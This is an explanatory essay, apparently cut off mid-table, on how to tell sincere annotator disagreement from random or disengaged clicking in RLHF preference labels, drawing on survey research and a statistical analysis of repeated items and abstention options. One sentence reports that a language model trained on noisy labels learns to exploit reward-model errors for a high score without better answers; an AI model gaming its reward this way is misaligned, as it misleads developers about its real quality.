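# Telling genuine disagreement from non-engagement in preference labels

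## Preference labels and what a split vote can mean

A preference label records one annotator's judgement of a language model's responses, usually as a choice between two responses to the same prompt and sometimes as a rating. AI developers collect very large numbers of these labels to train models towards responses that people favour and to test whether one model answers better than another. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, name safety training, personalization and evaluation as the areas where human preferences remain central, even as developers rely more on training signals that a computer can check.

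A preference label is easy to interpret when one response is clearly better than the other, but harder when annotators disagree. A split vote on a moral question may mean that the annotators come from communities with different values, or that people answered without considering the question.

### From a choice to a trained model

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrate the process with an item from PRISM, a public dataset of human ratings. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. The model Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the user should check a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer, and the label is the record of that choice. Developers ask for comparisons because most people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an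 ideal one.

The developer then trains a reward model on many such labels. The reward model is typically a pretrained language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the score of a response to a given prompt. Finally, the language model generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, trains the language model directly on the labels without a separate reward model, but it relies on the same formula for turning scores into choices.

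That formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(y) for the score of response y. Then

P(y1 preferred to y2) = sigmoid(r(y1) − r(y2)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If the two scores are equal, the formula gives each response a probability of one half. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a single pair of responses, if seven of ten annotators prefer y1, the best-fitting lead is about 0.85 points, where the sigmoid equals 0.7. If the vote is five to five, the best-fitting lead is zero. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change its predictions.

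The formula uses a single r for all annotators. As Liu and colleagues point out, this assumes that they all share the same preference mechanism. Any disagreement must then be random variation around a common score. If half the annotators always prefer y1 and the other half always prefer y2, the formula represents them as one population in which each annotator is equally likely to choose either response.

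Ghafouri and colleagues list three other, earlier assumptions: that each person has a preference about the response, that the task captures it, and that aggregation (any rule for turning many labels into one training target or score) recovers the true signal when people disagree. Research on value pluralism has mostly challenged the third assumption and rarely the first two, which fail when people vote without having a preference between the responses.

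### Why developers recruit diverse annotators

HH is an early preference dataset from Anthropic that researchers still use widely. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports, in a comparison of datasets, that HH came from 115 annotators, with one annotator per prompt and no published record of who gave which label. Because each prompt has only one label, a split vote cannot occur, so the dataset cannot record disagreement that may well exist among the people who use the model.

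Developers have since come to want a record of that disagreement. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, and starts from the position that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. Participants ranked four responses to each value-sensitive prompt. They agreed with a ranking based on OpenAI's own written rules about 80% of the time, and the differences were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI also acknowledged that participants' disagreements with one another reveal cultural divides where no single default will satisfy everyone.

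Three public datasets come up repeatedly in research on this problem.

- **PRISM.** Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who rated the responses of 21 language models on a sliding scale in 8,011 conversations. The researchers asked for conversations about personal values and about controversies as well as ordinary ones, though the sample still leaned White, Western and educated, and everyone in it spoke English.
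- **DICES.** Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, asked people to judge whether a chatbot's side of a provocative conversation was safe. One part covers 990 conversations and 173 raters in the United States and India; the other covers 350 conversations, every one of which all 123 American raters judged.
- **Community Alignment.** Zhang and colleagues at Meta collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who picked the best of four responses. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 shared prompts.

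PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so researchers can learn a lot from the dataset about each person but little about how different people would judge the same answer. With DICES and the shared prompts in Community Alignment, many people judged the same item, so split votes are directly visible.

A split vote does not show why the raters disagreed. A broader annotator pool should bring in more real differences of outlook, but it does not prevent careless work. Aroyo and colleagues removed 13 raters from the larger part of DICES and 19 of the 123 from the smaller part for low quality. Some had spent suspiciously little time on the task, and some had given every conversation the same label. So the raw data for a dataset built to preserve disagreement also contained a good number of labels that had little to do with the conversations.

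### Five to five

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether it is wrong for a terminally ill person to ask a doctor to end their life. Response A defends the request as the patient's decision. Response B holds that a doctor must never deliberately end a life, and recommends palliative care. Ten annotators must each choose one response, and they split five to five. At least three different situations could produce this vote.

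The ten may belong to two communities with opposed convictions. Five may think a competent adult has the right to make this decision, while the other five, perhaps for religious reasons, think nobody does. In that case, all ten read both responses and chose the one that matched their view. Researchers do find such conflicts when they ask people for their reasons. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) published what participants in an OpenAI survey wanted from answers to contested prompts, one of which asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. The criteria for that answer included avoiding moral or religious commentary, giving the Islamic context, and pointing out patriarchal power dynamics. No single response could meet all three. In a separate survey of 15,000 people in five countries, Zhang and colleagues found wide variation within each country in whether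 people preferred answers with traditional or secular values.

An even split may also mean that the ten annotators clicked at random. Ten coin flips give exactly five heads about a quarter of the time (252 of the 1,024 possible sequences), more often than any other number of heads. About two thirds of the time, the flips split six to four or closer. A developer should therefore expect an even or nearly even vote from ten people who read nothing, even though such a vote looks like a deep division in society.

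The remaining possibility is that all ten read carefully and found neither answer acceptable. They may think an assistant shouldn't take sides on assisted dying and should set out the considerations instead. The form didn't let them reject both answers, so each of them picked one, and the votes happened to split evenly. This is plausible because the responses offered are often more alike than the people judging them. When Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four answers to everyday prompts in the usual way, only 15% of sets, averaged across models, contained at least one answer expressing traditional values. An annotator with a traditional outlook would usually have had to choose among four answers that didn't express those values. The researchers therefore told the model to write deliberately varied responses for Community Alignment.

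In all three situations, the developer receives five labels for A and five for B, and *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proved that no analysis of such anonymous forced choices can tell the situations apart. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a score difference of zero each time, which implies that the two responses are equally good. That describes none of the three situations well. The two communities each find one response clearly better but disagree about which. The random clickers never compared the responses. The people who wanted neither answer may well consider the two equally bad, which the formula cannot record because it represents only differences between scores.

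### Two ways to misread the vote

A developer can treat sincere disagreement as noise, usually through majority voting, which keeps only the more popular answer. If the vote on assisted dying were six to four because one community was slightly larger in the pool, the training data would contain only that community's answer. The same would happen on every other question that divided the two groups in the same way, so the smaller community's view would disappear from the dataset. Discarding contested items has a similar effect. The original public release of HelpSteer2, a preference dataset from Nvidia, left out examples with high disagreement.

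In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual labels behind HelpSteer2 and a second dataset, MultiPref. Annotators had diverged on 24% of the examples in HelpSteer2 and about 39% in MultiPref. The researchers read samples of these cases and concluded that most came from differences in what people wanted and few from mistakes. The Bradley-Terry reward models they trained favoured one response about as strongly on divided pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed. Training on every individual label instead of the majority choice did not fix this. The zero difference worked out earlier holds for a pair considered alone. A real reward model scores all pairs with the same parameters, so what it learns from other pairs, such as a tendency to score longer answers higher, can presumably lead it to favour one response even where the annotators were evenly divided.

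This is good evidence that disagreement is often meaningful, but weaker evidence that it reflects moral conviction. The most common cause was how long the answer should be, which played a part in 38% of the sampled MultiPref disagreements and 44% of those from HelpSteer2. Disagreement over refusals on safety grounds appeared in 16% of the MultiPref sample and none of the HelpSteer2 sample. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) warn that majority voting on safety judgements lumps together misunderstood instructions, which call for better quality control, vague rules, which call for clearer ones, and real differences in values, which call for deliberation. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, goes further and treats the majority vote as a primary site of demographic discrimination.

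The opposite error is to mistake noise for genuine disagreement. A developer who takes the ten random clickers for two moral communities might preserve both "views" in the training data, or even build a personalized model for each, although random clicks contain no preferences to learn. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how random labels affect a reward model by substituting them for a growing share of the HelpSteer2 labels. They tested the resulting models on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, so guessing earns about 0.5.

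| Share of labels replaced at random | Average RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.843 |
| 25% | 0.804 |
| 50% | 0.757 |
| 75% | 0.722 |
| 100% | 0.532 |

The model learned essentially nothing when trained only on random labels. When Afsharrad and colleagues instead moved every label one step up or down the seven-step scale, the average stayed at 0.846, so labels unrelated to the item seem to do much more harm than labels that are slightly off.

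The middle rows of the table show the model losing only four points when a quarter of the labels are worthless, but the random labels in this experiment were spread evenly over the whole dataset, where sound labels on similar items could make up for them. Noise concentrated on a few contested moral questions, each with a handful of labels, would have much less to correct it, and the damage would hardly change an average over a general benchmark. According to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), reward models also tend to memorize the erroneous patterns in noisy labels, and the language model then learns to exploit those errors for a high score without giving better answers. The same paper estimates that about 39% of the labels in HH are noisy. Because each prompt had one annotator, it is hard to know how many of those labels are sincere minority judgements.

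Avoiding one of these errors tends to cause the other. Discarding every evenly split item keeps random clicks out of the training data but also removes the preferences of the two communities, while keeping every such item retains both. Both policies fail the ten people who wanted neither answer, because the data either omits their objection or records them as supporters of responses they would have rejected.

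## Genuine disagreement, low engagement and the cases between them

The three split votes on assisted dying looked alike because the labels recorded only the final click. The annotators differed in what they did before clicking, so the definitions have to start with that behavior.

Annotators genuinely disagree when they weigh the same question against their own standards and reach different answers. If they understood the question differently, or if one of them applied somebody else's standards, their labels may differ without any real disagreement. Non-engagement means answering without weighing the item, for example by clicking at random or always choosing the response on the left. Non-engagement is something one person does on one item, whereas genuine disagreement is a relation between people. They aren't opposites, because an annotator can engage fully and still agree with everyone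 else.

Discussions of annotation quality often conflate three questions: whether an annotator made an effort, whether they hold a view, and whether they differ from others. Effort can vary from one answer to the next, even within a day. A person can hold a view on a topic whether or not anyone asks about it. Whether they differ from others depends on everyone else's labels as well as their own. An ordinary preference dataset shows only these differences, which aren't enough to establish effort or views. An annotator who rarely agrees with the rest of the pool may be careless, or may be the only person in it with a particular religious upbringing.

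Other researchers draw the boundary elsewhere. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, contrast legitimate variation between people with annotation error, meaning labels given for invalid reasons such as sloppiness, misunderstood instructions or a faulty interface. This groups lazy annotators with confused ones, although they need different remedies. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, classify tasks instead of answers. They treat disagreement as noise when a task has one right answer, such as counting how often a name occurs in a document, and as signal when the task draws on the annotator's own experience and beliefs, such as judging whether a remark is sexist. They warn that even the second kind of task produces some noise through error and inattention. A developer can therefore use the kind of task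 to estimate roughly how much genuine disagreement to expect, but not to identify which labels express it.

### Where these distinctions come from

Survey researchers met the same problem decades before anyone trained a language model. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Converse analysed interviews in which the same American voters answered the same policy questions several times over four years, usually about two years apart. On a typical question, about 13 in 20 people took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. Converse estimated from congressional votes that about 18 in 20 members of Congress would do so.

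The first interview predicted answers in the third about as well as the second interview did. If voters had been gradually changing their minds, their answers should have been harder to predict over four years than over two. The only credible model that fitted this pattern divided the public sharply into people with perfectly stable opinions and people whose answers varied at random. If that division held for the typical question, six people in 20 had an opinion and 14 were guessing, seven of whom landed on the same side again by chance. The model fitted almost exactly for a question about the roles of government and private business in housing and electric power. It fitted other questions less closely, which Converse attributed to a small number of people who had moved from one real opinion to another.

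Bad wording cannot explain all of this, because people who showed a strong interest in a topic elsewhere in the interview gave much steadier answers to the standard questions about it. Converse concluded that on any one issue, large parts of the public "simply do not belong on the dimension at all". An answer from such a person is a non-attitude. People can give one without being lazy. Krosnick (1999) notes in *Survey Research* that people have offered opinions on obscure and even fictitious subjects, partly to avoid seeming uninformed.

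Tourangeau and Rasinski described answering an attitude question as a four-stage process in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (1988). In Krosnick's version, the respondent interprets the question, searches memory for relevant information, combines it into a judgement, and picks the option that matches. People often settle for an acceptable answer that takes less effort. Krosnick called this satisficing, a word borrowed from the economist Herbert Simon, and set out the theory in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991).

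Weak satisficing means going through all four steps with less care, such as by taking the first response that seems reasonable. Strong satisficing means skipping the search and the judgement and choosing whatever looks defensible, or anything at all. Non-engagement is close to strong satisficing. Weak satisficing is better described as low engagement, and its answers still contain some information about what the person thinks.

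Krosnick lists three conditions that make satisficing more likely: a difficult task, limited ability and low motivation. A conscientious annotator who is tired, or who has to compare two long, confusing responses, can meet these conditions as easily as a cheat. The conditions may also affect some communities more than others. According to the presidential address *Far From Ordinary Questions*, in the journal *Public Opinion Quarterly*, measurements become less comparable across a population when a question is particularly hard for some groups. A community whose members read the prompts in a second language could therefore seem to have weaker or odder preferences simply because the task is harder for them.

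Even a careful answer may not report a view the person held before being asked. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) reviews experiments in which equivalent ways of asking produced different preferences. In one, gamblers at a Las Vegas casino compared two bets. One offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and otherwise lost 24. The other offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and otherwise lost 5. Both were worth nine chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. Yet of those who chose the safer bet, 87% set a higher selling price on the riskier one. People seem to focus on the size of the prize when setting a price and on the odds when choosing.

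The same thing happens with more serious matters. Given a choice between two road safety programmes, 67% of respondents preferred the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups filled in a missing figure to make the programmes equally attractive, and their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. Annotators who pick between two responses might likewise rank them in the opposite order from annotators who rate each on a scale, even if both groups have the same values.

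Economists who suspected carelessness raised the stakes and controlled for a long list of possible flaws, but the preference reversals persisted. They disappeared only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Slovic argues that people who form preferences on the spot can still reach different and equally legitimate conclusions if they think them through, and that a survey designer can help them build a defensible judgement instead of pretending to uncover an existing one.

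### Four types of label

Ghafouri and colleagues bring these strands together in a taxonomy of annotation responses, each type with a characteristic sign and a recommended treatment.

| Type | What lies behind the label | Typical sign | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the annotator answers because the task requires it | Extreme changes when the same item returns, on content that gives no basis for a preference | Exclude or give less weight |
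| Constructed preference | A judgement assembled on the spot from whatever stands out | Different answers to equivalent wordings | Ask in a better way; interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | A failure of the measuring process | Answers that make no sense for the content, such as a high score for a response that only repeats the prompt | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator's values or tastes, perhaps not fully settled | Stability over time and across wordings; consistency with related attitudes and actual choices | Train on it, using methods that preserve differences |

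They also put the problem in symbols. Let θ be an annotator's preference on an item: 1 for response A, 0 for response B, and ∅ if there is none. Let r(c) be the recorded answer under conditions c, such as the wording, the order of the responses and the time of day. When a preference exists, two sets of conditions that pose the same question should almost always produce the same answer:

P(r(c₁) = r(c₂) | θ ≠ ∅) ≈ 1.

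A forced choice allows r only two values, so an annotator with no preference still leaves a label that looks like one.

The notation has no term for effort, and the table has no row for non-engagement. An annotator with a firm view can still click at random, in which case θ is 1 but r is a coin flip. Ghafouri and colleagues count some inattentive answers as measurement artifacts, and other inattentive answers would presumably look like non-attitudes. The classification affects what the developer does next, because discarding a label is a smaller step than screening out the annotator who gave it. Consistent answers don't prove engagement, because satisficing can inflate measures of consistency (*Survey Satisficing Inflates Reliability and Validity Measures*), and an annotator who gives every item the same score will give the same scores again if asked to repeat the task.

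The line between non-attitudes and constructed preferences is also less clear than the table suggests. Ghafouri and colleagues draw it according to the content being judged. They classify an annotator who scored the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions as having a non-attitude, because a greeting gives people little to prefer. They classify one who wavered over a neutral answer about a controversial celebrity as having constructed a preference, because there were real considerations on both sides. But Converse's clearest non-attitudes concerned a central political controversy. Applied strictly, the content rule would make any unstable answer about assisted dying a constructed preference, even if the annotator had never thought about the subject and had none of the relevant considerations in mind.

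Annotators can also interpret the same word differently. Psychologists say that a question has measurement invariance when it works the same way across groups. The invariance fails if one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative, another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and a third takes it to mean practical. Each may still answer consistently, so repeating items will not reveal that they interpret the word differently. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators about how they read the criteria, or using differential item functioning analysis, which looks for questions that work differently across groups.

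### What counts as a spammer

The annotation literature has an older word, "spammers", for the people whom developers want to exclude, but no agreed definition of it. Raykar and Yu (2011), in *Ranking annotators for crowdsourced labeling tasks*, describe spammers as annotators who assign labels randomly, for example without looking at the item. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, compare this with several competing definitions. Buchholz and Latorre emphasize money, saying that spammers ignore the instructions because faster work pays better. Rothwell and colleagues count annotators as spammers only if they act intentionally, and expect repeated patterns instead of randomness. An honest worker who starts clicking at random from exhaustion after two hours is therefore a spammer by Raykar and Yu's description but not by Rothwell's. Gadiraju and colleagues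 add that genuine annotators sometimes behave like spammers, for example by failing an attention check for an innocent reason.

MACE, a widely used statistical model of annotators, assumes that on each item an annotator either gives the correct answer or spams, drawing a label from a habitual pattern. This allows for good workers who sometimes spam. But it also assumes that each item has a correct answer, so on a contested moral question the model must treat a sincere minority vote as spam unless it infers that the minority's answer is correct.

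In the two datasets Fleisig and colleagues studied, most of the annotators whom the original researchers had excluded gave answers with much the same distribution as everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to give unusually fixed answers. This evidence doesn't settle how to define a spammer. It seems safest to reserve the term for a person whose labels, over many items, do not depend on the items' content. This definition leaves out motive because labels rarely reveal it.

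### Six difficult annotators

Suppose a careful reader studies two responses on assisted dying, thinks about them for several minutes, and still has no preference. The form requires a choice, so she picks A. She has engaged and would pass any attention check, but her label records a non-attitude. Removing her from the pool would be wrong, and so would counting her as a supporter of A. Her position also differs from judging the two responses equally good. Xu and colleagues argue that ties of that kind reveal something real about how people value things and should be recorded as ties.

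A "no opinion" button would help the careful reader who has no leaning. But Krosnick found that people also choose such options because they are ambivalent, do not understand the question or want to avoid the work, and that when researchers press them for an opinion, their answers are often valid. If the careful reader's few minutes of thought had produced a leaning, it would have been a constructed preference.

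An annotator whose religious tradition rejects both responses may click at random because the form has no way to say so. He holds a strong view and has considered the item well enough to reject both responses, so his label is a measurement artifact caused by the form. Krosnick reports that survey respondents generally choose among the listed answers even when the best one is missing. After twenty such items, the annotator may well stop reading and no longer engage at all. It is right to discard his clicks from both before and after he stops reading, since they contain no comparison of the two responses, but only a "neither" option would have recorded the tradition's objection.

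The opposite mistake is to treat an annotator with a firm moral rule as disengaged. Suppose she believes that no assistant should ever endorse ending a life, and she rejects the response that does so within seconds, on this item and on forty others like it. Her speed and uniformity resemble a spammer's, but she did the hard thinking long ago, and Krosnick lists having a judgement ready in advance among the things that make it easier to answer well. Her choices also depend on the content of the responses. If the two responses swapped places, she would still reject the same one, whereas somebody who always clicks on the left would not. Her labels are genuine preferences, and where they conflict with those of people who weighed the matter differently, the disagreement is genuine too. It would be fair to call her engagement low only if she applied the rule without noticing that a prompt concerned,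 say, a sick horse.

Annotators must choose the more helpful response, and one reads "helpful" as "comforting" while others read it as "informative". He made an effort and has a view, but he and the others were answering different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues would repair the instructions instead of training a personalized model for him. That is reasonable if he would have chosen differently had he known how the others understood the word. If he knows and still insists that a dying person most needs comfort from an answer, the disagreement is about values after all, and an instruction that defines "helpful" as "informative" would suppress it. Kraus and Kroll retell a cautionary story about researchers who defined television violence so tightly that their annotators agreed well, but *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as a crime series about a Texas Ranger.

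An ambivalent annotator may choose A when the prompt mentions "dignity" and B when it mentions "killing". Zaller and Feldman (1992) argue that most people answer survey questions from whatever ideas come to mind at the time, which would produce this pattern. Such an annotator has several conflicting views rather than none, and the wording brings some of them to mind. Her label is a constructed preference. The developer can learn something from it about which considerations move her, but a single answer is little evidence of what she would choose under another wording. An equally torn annotator who saw the other prompt might appear to disagree with her, even if the two would agree on everything after a short conversation.

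The last annotator tries to guess what the employer wants. He may carefully compare the responses line by line with what he imagines the company's policy to be. He is weighing the item, so he is not simply failing to engage. Krosnick would probably still classify this as strong satisficing if the annotator picks what will seem reasonable to the researcher without consulting his own opinion. As evidence of his values, the label is an artifact of the employment relationship. It is also unlikely to show up as disagreement, because annotators who all make the same guess will appear to share a preference. The label is faulty only if the developer wanted his own judgement, since an annotator asked to apply a written policy would be doing his job by setting that judgement aside.

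### A line or a gradient

Effort varies by degrees. Krosnick places careful answering and strong satisficing at the two ends of a continuum, and most people move along it during a questionnaire. The taxonomy also treats how settled a view is as a matter of degree, with no signal in non-attitudes, partial signal in constructed preferences and strong signal in genuine ones. The main evidence for a sharp line between having a view and having none is Converse's question about government and private business, but that line divided people on only one issue. Someone with no view on electric power could have a firm one on school desegregation.

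But a single scale from noise to signal is misleading. An annotator who reads "helpful" as "comforting" may give strong, stable and well-considered answers to a different question, and giving those labels half weight would not turn them into answers to the intended one. The same is true of labels from an annotator who guesses what the employer wants. Effort and settledness vary by degree, while whether annotators answered the intended question and whether they used their own standards are closer to yes-or-no matters. The dispute over comfort shows that even these can be arguable.

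There is no natural boundary for excluding labels, so a developer who sets a cut-off is deciding how much error to accept. Where the data permit, it makes more sense to apply the cut-off to individual labels than to annotators, since the same annotator can weigh one item carefully and rush the next. Xu and colleagues describe reliably separating error from legitimate variation as an open problem, and say that written explanations from annotators help but don't fully solve it.

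### Should validity come first?

Ghafouri and colleagues use the taxonomy to argue that developers should ask whether labels measure preferences before asking how to combine them.

1. Methods for combining labels, including those designed to preserve minority views, assume that each label expresses a preference.
2. Some labels express no preference, and others express one that depends on the wording or on a private reading of the criterion.
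3. A combining rule will turn all of these into a score, although each kind of label calls for a different treatment.
4. Developers therefore need to know what the labels contain before they can choose a suitable rule.

The first step applies even to personalized reward models, which can learn what each annotator prefers only if the annotator has a preference. The second step rests on the survey research and on experiments with PRISM and another dataset, PluriHarms, in which annotators scored identical or similar items very differently. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this step has limits. Comparing two concrete answers is often more direct than judging an abstract policy, and most people probably do have a stable preference when one response is clearly better. The premise is most plausible for unfamiliar or value-laden comparisons, which are also the ones where communities differ. Ghafouri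 and colleagues argue that inattention alone would not explain the inconsistency, because it persists among annotators who pass attention checks and because of how it varies with wording and content.

The most serious objection, aimed at the third step, is that statisticians already have the tools. A Bradley-Terry model can include separate parameters for each annotator, and a hierarchical model can add effects for each item, so a rich enough noise model might account for every irregularity. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that the four types differ in kind and need different responses. A label with no information about values should be excluded, while a label that is informative only under a particular wording is a reason to write better questions. They add that less consistent annotators also rated content as less harmful, so the inconsistency they measured has a direction, whereas errors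 in ordinary noise models are assumed to cancel out.

Suppose an annotator sees the same pair many times and chooses A in 75% of cases. If her choices vary because different legitimate considerations come to mind, Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on this as a weak preference can be defensible. The Bradley-Terry formula would represent it as a lead of about 1.1 points for A. But if she always clicks on the left, and A appears there three times in four, the percentage and the fitted lead would be the same even though she has no preference.

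This argument works better against a simple noise model than a rich one. A model with a term for screen position could correct for the left-clicker, and one with a parameter for each annotator's leniency could absorb at least some of the directional bias. In principle, a statistician could include all four types in a single model and estimate validity and preference together, so checking validity first need not mean a separate stage of work. But no model can supply missing data. Separating the two explanations of the 75% requires a record of which response appeared on the left, and identifying the other types requires repeated items, alternative wordings or evidence of how people understood the criteria. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the most widely used preference datasets mostly lack such information.

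The argument is therefore strongest as a demand on how developers collect labels. They need not repeat every question, since repeating a small subset would reveal something about validity at modest cost. The benefit for training is less certain, because Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting labels by these signs produces a better reward model.

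## What votes alone cannot reveal, and what repeats and abstentions add

Recording which response appeared on the left adds information that votes lack. Saravanan and colleagues worked out more generally what a developer must collect to tell lasting disagreement from noise. Their results concern the labels themselves, so they hold for any statistical model the developer later fits.

### Three quantities behind one vote

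On a single item, such as the two responses on assisted dying, an annotator's answer scores +1 if she favours response A, −1 if she favours B, and 0 if she favours neither, whether because she finds them equal, rejects both or cannot decide. A form with only two buttons cannot record the zeros.

In the model, each annotator has a stable type z, which covers everything lasting that shapes her answers, including her values, her tastes and how she reads the instructions. Her answers can vary each time she sees the item. Let a(z) be the probability that she answers 0 (no preference), and m(z) her average answer. Someone who always favours A has m = 1, and someone who favours A three times in four and B otherwise has m = 0.5. An annotator who has no preference 30% of the time cannot average more than 0.7 in either direction, and in general |m(z)| ≤ 1 − a(z).

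Three quantities then describe the annotator pool on this item:

- mu, the mean of m(z), is the average preference.
- tau, the variance of m(z), is the persistent disagreement.
- alpha, the mean of a(z), is the "non-binary mass", the share of answers that favour neither response.

Tau measures how much the annotators' average answers differ, so one person's wavering does not add to it. This is different from the variance of the labels, which is the same for every five-to-five vote. If all ten annotators flip coins, each has an average of zero and tau is 0. If half always choose A and half always choose B, tau is 1. If all ten want neither response, tau is again 0, but alpha is 1.

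### Why forced choices fix only the average

Suppose the form has two buttons, nobody records who gave which label, and annotators without a preference choose a button by tossing a fair coin. The coin tosses average out to zero, so the probability of a vote for A is (1 + mu)/2. Because this formula contains neither tau nor alpha, a developer with enough votes can learn mu as precisely as she likes but nothing else.

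The theorem gives the exact range of possibilities that remain for any value of mu:

0 ≤ alpha ≤ 1 − |mu| and 0 ≤ tau ≤ 1 − alpha − mu².

A vote of 70% for A, for example, means that mu is 0.4. These three pools would all produce it:

| Pool | tau | alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Every annotator chooses A 70% of the time | 0 | 0 |
| 70% always choose A and 30% always choose B | 0.84 | 0 |
| 40% always choose A and 60% have no preference | 0.24 | 0.6 |

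The proof starts from the inequality |m| ≤ 1 − a. Averaging it over the pool gives |mu| ≤ 1 − alpha. Because m lies between −1 and 1, m² is at most |m|, so the mean of m² is also at most 1 − alpha. That mean equals tau + mu², so tau is at most 1 − alpha − mu².

Saravanan and colleagues construct pools of annotators to show that every combination within these limits can occur. If all annotators are identical, each with m = mu and a = alpha, then tau is 0. If the pool contains only people who always choose A, people who always choose B, and a share alpha who never have a preference, tau reaches its upper limit. Mixing these two pools in different proportions produces every value of tau in between without changing mu or alpha.

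Suppose two pools have the same mu, but the right choice is to average the labels for one and personalize for the other. A rule that uses only the votes will behave the same way on both, so it must choose wrongly at least half the time on one of them, however many votes it has. The exception is a unanimous population, since tau and alpha must both be zero if mu is 1 or −1.

Assuming a fair coin is generous, because people who reject both responses may well lean towards the one that seems less risky. Suppose 40% of annotators want neither answer on assisted dying and the rest split evenly. If those who want neither choose B four times in five, B receives 62% of the votes, even though people with a real preference are evenly divided. A developer who doesn't know how reluctant annotators choose cannot recover even mu, which may differ from the observed average by as much as alpha.

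### What a second answer adds

Suppose each annotator sees the same item twice, and we record which answers came from the same person. Let Y₁ and Y₂ be an annotator's two forced choices, each +1 or −1. Their product is +1 if they match and −1 if they differ. If the answers are independent given the annotator's type z, the product averages m(z)² for annotators of that type and mu² + tau across the pool. We already know mu from the votes, so subtracting mu² gives tau, which is the covariance between an annotator's two answers.

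The result is easier to use in terms of disagreement rates. For any two answers coded +1 or −1, the probability that they differ is (1 − their average product)/2. Answers from two different annotators have an average product of mu², which gives:

disagreement between annotators = (1 − mu²)/2

disagreement within annotators = (1 − mu² − tau)/2

The rate at which people contradict each other exceeds the rate at which they contradict themselves by tau/2, so a developer can use the difference to measure persistent disagreement.

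Suppose 40% of the pool always choose A, 40% always choose B, and the remaining 20% click at random. The annotators' averages are 1, −1 and 0, so mu is 0 and tau is 0.8. Two labels from different annotators disagree half the time, as they would if everyone clicked at random. Two labels from the same annotator disagree only if she is one of the random clickers and her second click differs from her first, which has probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The gap between the two rates is 0.4, or half of tau. In a pool of only random clickers, both rates would be 0.5 and the gap would be zero.

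A tau of 0.8 could mean that 20% of the pool clicked at random, or that everyone has a side and chooses it about 95% of the time. In both pools, annotators contradict themselves on one repeat in ten. A third showing would not separate the pools either, since 85% of annotators would give three identical answers in both. With four showings, 82.5% of the first pool and 80.5% of the second would answer identically every time, a difference that would take thousands of annotators to detect. Following each person over many repeated items separates the pools much more easily, because a random clicker will contradict herself on about half of them.

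To learn alpha, the developer needs to let annotators decline to choose. With a third button for this, alpha is the share of answers that use it, and mu is the share for A minus the share for B. The third button doesn't reveal tau, because annotators who flip a coin and never press it produce the same counts as two firm camps of equal size. Only repeats can tell these cases apart. Repeated forced choices can't determine alpha exactly, because someone with no preference who tosses a coin looks the same as someone whose preference changes at random. In the worked example, repeats alone would leave alpha anywhere between 0 and 0.2.

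Alpha also counts presses of the third button, which may not mean indifference. If the 20% who click at random spread their clicks evenly over three buttons, a third of their clicks will land on the third button, and the developer will record an alpha of about 0.07 even if nobody considered the item and judged it a tie.

### When repeats mislead

The derivation assumes that a person's two answers are independent given her type, which fails if she remembers her first answer. If the random clickers in the example remember their earlier click half the time and repeat it, within-annotator disagreement falls from 0.1 to 0.05 and the estimate of tau rises from 0.8 to 0.9. If they always remember, everyone in the pool appears to have a firm conviction. Real changes of mind lower the estimate. If a tenth of the people with convictions switched sides between showings, in equal numbers each way, it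 would drop to 0.64, and the developer would count their reconsideration as noise. A longer interval between showings gives people more time to forget their answers, but also to change their minds.

Habits that have nothing to do with the responses can also look like convictions. If the 20% always click on the left instead of at random, the votes the developer sees depend on how the form orders the responses.

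| Order of the responses | Within-annotator disagreement | Estimated tau |
|---|---|---|
| A on the left for everyone, both times | 0 | 0.96 |
| Random for each annotator, then unchanged | 0 | 1 |
| Random at every showing | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Random at first, then reversed | 0.2 | 0.6 |

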